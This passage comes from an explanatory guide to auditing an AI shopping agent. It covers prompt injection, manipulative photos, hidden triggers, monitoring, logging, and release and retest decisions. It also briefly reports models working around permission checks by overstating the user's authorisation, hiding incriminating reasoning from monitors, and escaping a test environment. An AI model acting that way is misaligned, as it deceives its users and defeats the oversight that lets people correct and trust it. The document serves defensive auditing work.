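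Real agents fall between these extremes, since they meet different pages and their answers vary somewhat. Some evidence suggests they share many weaknesses. Nearly all of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* relied on three families of models, and photos that Cherep and colleagues optimised with one model also worked on eight others. But computed images mostly failed to transfer between model families, and in the Washington study, the browsers differed widely in what their agents could reach.

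None of this evidence includes a case in which one image misled agents on a large scale. Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, told Digiday that "when you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT". That is a sales argument, but it explains why an advertiser or attacker might spend more effort on a popular agent than on any one shopper.

Testing an attack on several models would show the auditor how widely it works, but would not make the copies less alike. Monitoring could limit the damage, for example by raising an alarm when thousands of agents suddenly switch to the same little-known kettle.

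### What a limited audit still catches

An audit can still be useful despite its many gaps. Developers report steep falls in attack success rates, and report some tests in which no attack got past all the safeguards. Many of the attacks that agents encounter today are also unsophisticated. Chen, Chen and Karray cite two scans of the web that found tens of thousands of pages with instructions for AI systems. Most of these instructions were crude, and the models that the researchers tested mostly ignored them.

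Customers are most likely to encounter the failures that are easiest to cause. An ordinary seller can brighten a photo with an editing app, and any shop can pre-tick the box for a warranty. An auditor with black-box access can find both weaknesses in a few hundred runs, and the developer can fix them before anyone loses money. These tests are worth running even though they can't detect a hidden trigger.

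The table sorts the gaps by what could close them. The marks are judgements. "Closable" means somebody could reliably find the problem, even if the developer never fixes it.

| Gap | Most useful step | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that vary by connection or account | Test from home connections with ordinary accounts | Closable before release |
| Misleading links and hidden text | Add both to the test pages | Closable before release |
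| Data crossing between sites | Plant an invented secret and see where it goes | Closable before release |
| Malicious browser extensions | Run the agent in a browser without extensions | Closable before release |
| False information carried into the next session | Test sequences of two or more sessions | Closable before release |
| New or rare kinds of page | Collect pages behind disputed orders | Closable only by monitoring |
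| Cloaking | Keep comparing the agent's page with a person's | Closable only by monitoring |
| Unknown flaws in the product | Accept and act on outside reports | Closable only by monitoring |
| Small losses over months | Follow customers' orders over time | Closable only by monitoring |
| Sellers who adapt their photos | Repeat the photo tests with current listings | Closable only by monitoring |
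| An agent that recognises the test | Compare realistic and obviously artificial shops | Not known to be closable |
| Hidden triggers | Check the model's origin and search its weights | Not known to be closable |
| One flaw shared by many users | Watch for sudden, identical changes in purchases | Not known to be closable |

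## Deciding on release and repeating the audit

Some of these gaps will still be open when Cartwright's developer has to decide whether to release the agent as tested, release it with limits, fix the faults and retest, or withhold it. There is no accepted rule for making this choice from audit results, so the steps below are proposals, except those attributed to a named company.

The developer can start by estimating what each fault would cost customers. Suppose one order in ten comes with a preselected $9 warranty. Cartwright paid for the warranty in 44% of test runs, so the average loss is 0.1 × 0.44 × $9, or about 40 cents per order. Over a million orders, that is nearly $400,000, which the developer can weigh against the cost of a fix. The harm from a leaked home address can't be priced this way, so failures that expose personal data need a separate limit. The developer and the auditor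 should agree on this limit and the one for financial losses before testing.

Withholding an agent makes sense if it has a serious failure with no working remedy. A limited release suits an agent whose remaining faults can do only small, recoverable harm, and it lets developers see how the agent handles real pages. Anthropic released its Chrome extension in stages, moving it from a research preview to a beta for all Max plan subscribers partly because the extension had become more resistant to planted instructions.

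### Remedies and what they cost the user

| Finding | Remedy | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A page adds an unwanted item | A program compares the cart with the request before payment | Some orders stop over harmless differences, such as a delivery fee |
| A message gets the agent to spend money | Spending cap for each task | The agent can't finish an order that costs slightly more |
| A message asks for personal data | The harness enters the address only at the chosen shop's checkout | The user types it by hand elsewhere |
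| A photo changes the choice between similar products | The agent chooses from a plain table of prices, sizes and ratings | The agent ignores colour, style and visible quality |
| A photo changes the choice where looks matter | Image normalisation | Slower shopping, and real differences may disappear |
| Presentation changes the judgement of a person or a home | No hiring or housing choices | The user has to make the shortlist |

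A spending cap works best if it matches the limit in the user's request. Cartwright's general limit of $200 would allow the warranty, but a cap at the user's limit of $40 would block it, since the $9 warranty would raise the total from $34 to $43. A $5 extra would still fit under that cap, so the developer also needs the cart check.

The harness should itself store the price limit, because an agent may lose track of it during a long task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of software that shortens an agent's history by summarising earlier steps. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints.

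The comparison table prevents a sunlit kitchen or an altered photo from influencing the final choice, as long as the harness fills the table from the page's text. It doesn't protect against false text or a preference for the first row. If the user cares how the kettle looks, Cartwright could show photos of the two or three best matches and let the user pick.

For job applications, removing the photos may be enough. If presentation still changes which applicants the agent shortlists, the developer should exclude hiring tasks altogether. A housing agent could still filter homes by rent, size and location and leave the final choice to the user. The harness should enforce these exclusions, since a line in the terms of service may not satisfy European regulators.

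### Why the user's approval is a weak safeguard

Asking the user to approve every order may not fix the problems an audit finds, even if it is easy to add. If one order in 100 is wrong, someone who places five orders a week will see a wrong one about once every five months. Many people would probably stop reading the requests long before the first wrong one. Even an attentive user can't tell from a request to buy the $38 kettle that its photo influenced the agent's choice.

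Many browser agents leave users little chance to step in. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts them at levels 4 and 5 on a five-level scale of autonomy, where the user only approves actions or watches. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, now uses automatic checks by default. One looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads, and another blocks actions that look dangerous.

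Approval also fails if the agent can use it more than once. Shah and Kathrotia describe agents that carry out an approved action several times because they retry it or resume after a crash. If a checkout page stalled, Cartwright could order three kettles on one approval. The harness can prevent this by counting the uses of each approval and keeping the count where the agent can't change it. Models also occasionally work around permission checks. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 doing this in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored internally, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

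Requests for approval would be more useful if they were rare and specific. Cartwright could pay without asking when the order matches what the user asked for, and otherwise ask something like "This order includes a $9 protection plan that you did not request. Keep it?"

### Retesting on pages that the engineers have not seen

A fix can work on the pages that engineers used to make it and fail on others. If they train Cartwright to untick any box labelled "2-year protection plan", it may still pay for "Extended cover". The auditor should therefore hold back some shops, page layouts and photos for the retest. Once the engineers have studied the failures on those pages, the next retest needs new pages.

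A good result can also depend on an outdated attacker. In Anthropic's coding tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 with safeguards on succeeded in 0.09% of attempts, but the stronger attacker that the company introduced in September succeeded in 15.76%. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a sensible combination of rerunning old jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) and adding new rounds of automated attacks.

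Each retest gives an unimproved agent another chance to pass by luck. If messages still succeed in 8% of scenarios, the chance of seeing no failure in 30 independent scenarios is 0.92³⁰, or about 8%. A developer who can try five times, with new scenarios each time, has a 35% chance of at least one clean result. The audit report should give the number of retests and all their results.

### What developers publish

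Public information about agents is scarcest on safety. In their survey of 30 agents at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, compared with 227 of all 1,350 entries. Some companies may have run tests they did not publish, since the survey relied on public documents and developers' corrections, and only four developers responded with substantive comments.

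Anthropic publishes attack rates for browser use and computer use, with and without safeguards. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against three models with reasoning on, from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5:

| Model | Browser use, safeguards off | Browser use, safeguards on | Computer use, safeguards off | Computer use, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
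| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.14% | 5.11% |

With safeguards on, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 look equally safe in a browser. But a company that built its own browser agent on one of these models might not have Anthropic's safeguards, and then the difference between 0.93% and 29.7% would matter a great deal. The safeguards helped much less in computer use. The two tests used different scenarios and attackers, so they don't show that screenshots were the reason. Still, a buyer of a computer-use agent shouldn't rely on the browser figures.

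OpenAI's short safety overview for Astra says the model resists planted instructions much better than its predecessor, but it leaves the rates to the full system card. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic reported that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat, so a single combined figure could hide the risk that matters for a shopping agent. Google reported no tests of such attacks in the documents that VentureBeat compared in June. However, the September card from Anthropic, a competitor, reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases on Gray Swan's benchmark.

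These figures all measure planted instructions. None of them would help a buyer find out whether a better photo changes what the agent buys.

Publishing a rate helps buyers more than attackers. A hostile seller learns from it roughly where an agent is weak, but still has to find a message or photo that works. Publishing a successful one would save the seller that work. The auditor should therefore publish the rates and the test conditions, but give the working attacks only to the developer. Another auditor could check the attacks under a confidentiality agreement, so buyers don't have to take the rates on trust.

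### Events that should reopen the audit

| Event | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Cartwright moves to a newer open model | All of them, with altered photos computed for the new model |
| Changed harness | The detector becomes less sensitive | Planted messages, page design and false alarms |
| New permission | Cartwright may read the user's email | New tests with hostile emails, then tests for data leaks |
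| New kind of site | Cartwright starts booking hotels | Photos and page design on hotel sites |
| Reported incident | A customer disputes an order | A copy of the page involved, then variations on it |

A yearly audit would miss most model changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced new versions on November 9, ten weeks after their predecessors, with improvements in vision and other areas. Developers who build agents on these models should budget for several audits a year or upgrade less often.

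A change to the harness can matter as much as a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 has a safety filter that hands some requests to older models. In Anthropic's browser test without added safeguards, this happened in about 16% of the 1,100 attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of the attempts where an older model took over and 0.9% of the rest. The older models may not explain the whole gap, since the filter may have reacted to especially difficult scenarios. Still, testing Fable 5.1 without the filter would have missed most of these failures.

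An incident at another company can also be a reason to look again. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its stored records and found three earlier incidents.

### Bug bounties and stored logs

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they find, so testing can continue after the auditor has left. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long bounty before Sonnet 5's release. Participants attacked several companies' models in 11 new scenarios without knowing which model they faced, and each could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 0.19% of the time, compared with 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Claude models ran without product safeguards, while the others ran as their companies offer them.

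These rates depend on who takes part and how many failed attempts they make, so they don't measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. Only three of the scenarios involved computer use. For Cartwright, the developer could keep a copy of the invented shop open all year and pay anyone whose page or photo gets the agent to misspend dummy money.

Stored logs help to explain failures that customers report. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, but the model has also become less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, according to OpenAI. A log should therefore record what the agent saw and did, whatever explanation it gave. For agents that use screenshots, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping:

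- the original screenshot, because the page may have changed by the time anyone investigates
- the element or position that the agent clicked, linked to that screenshot
- the time, the approval that covered the action, and how often the agent has used that approval

Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so the auditor can detect deletions and later edits. A developer who can rewrite the whole log could still hide changes, but the auditor could guard against that by collecting the latest hash every day.

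Shah and Kathrotia put deliberate faults into 120 simulated runs. They traced 98.3% of the faults to the right step using their full records, compared with 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. They chose faults that their records were designed to reveal, and none involved a misleading picture, so the method may do worse on visual failures.

Screenshots make these logs expensive to store and intrusive. A thousand text records take up about half a megabyte, while a thousand screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or more. A checkout page may also show the user's name, address and past orders. The harness can replace an identifier in text with a hash, but it can't do that in a picture. Shah and Kathrotia suggest cropping the images, storing only what changed between them, or blacking out personal details before saving them. Cropping can destroy evidence, since a picture of the clicked button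 may leave out the countdown beside it. The developer could keep full screenshots for 30 days, and longer only for disputed orders.

### A decision note for Cartwright

Based on the invented results above, the developer's note could read:

Version 1.0 will not go on sale, and the agent will be fixed and retested. It paid for a preselected warranty in 44 of 100 runs, and an attacker who could revise each message succeeded in 9 of 30 scenarios with the detector on. A better photo raised purchases of the $38 kettle by 14 percentage points, and 9 of 20 altered photos had their intended effect.

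In version 1.1, the harness will store the user's price limit, check the cart before paying and enter the address only at the chosen shop's checkout. Cartwright will use a text table to choose between qualifying products. It will not rank job applicants, tenants or homes.

For the retest, the auditor will use pages and photos that the engineers have not seen. Version 1.1 must not pay for any unwanted extras on 150 pages. The attacker may succeed in at most 3 of 60 scenarios, and none of those successes may expose personal data. A better photo may lead the agent to pay at most 68 cents more for a $34 kettle. The auditor will also repeat the false-alarm test and try 20 new altered photos.

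Even with 3 successes in 60 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as 12%. If version 1.1 passes, the developer will therefore limit the first release to 5,000 invited customers for three months. They may use it only at shops the developer has checked, and may spend no more than $50 per task or their own limit, whichever is lower. The developer will publish the rates for both versions and the number of retests, but not the messages or photos that worked.

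**Next audit.** Any event in the table above reopens the audit, and the results expire after six months in any case.
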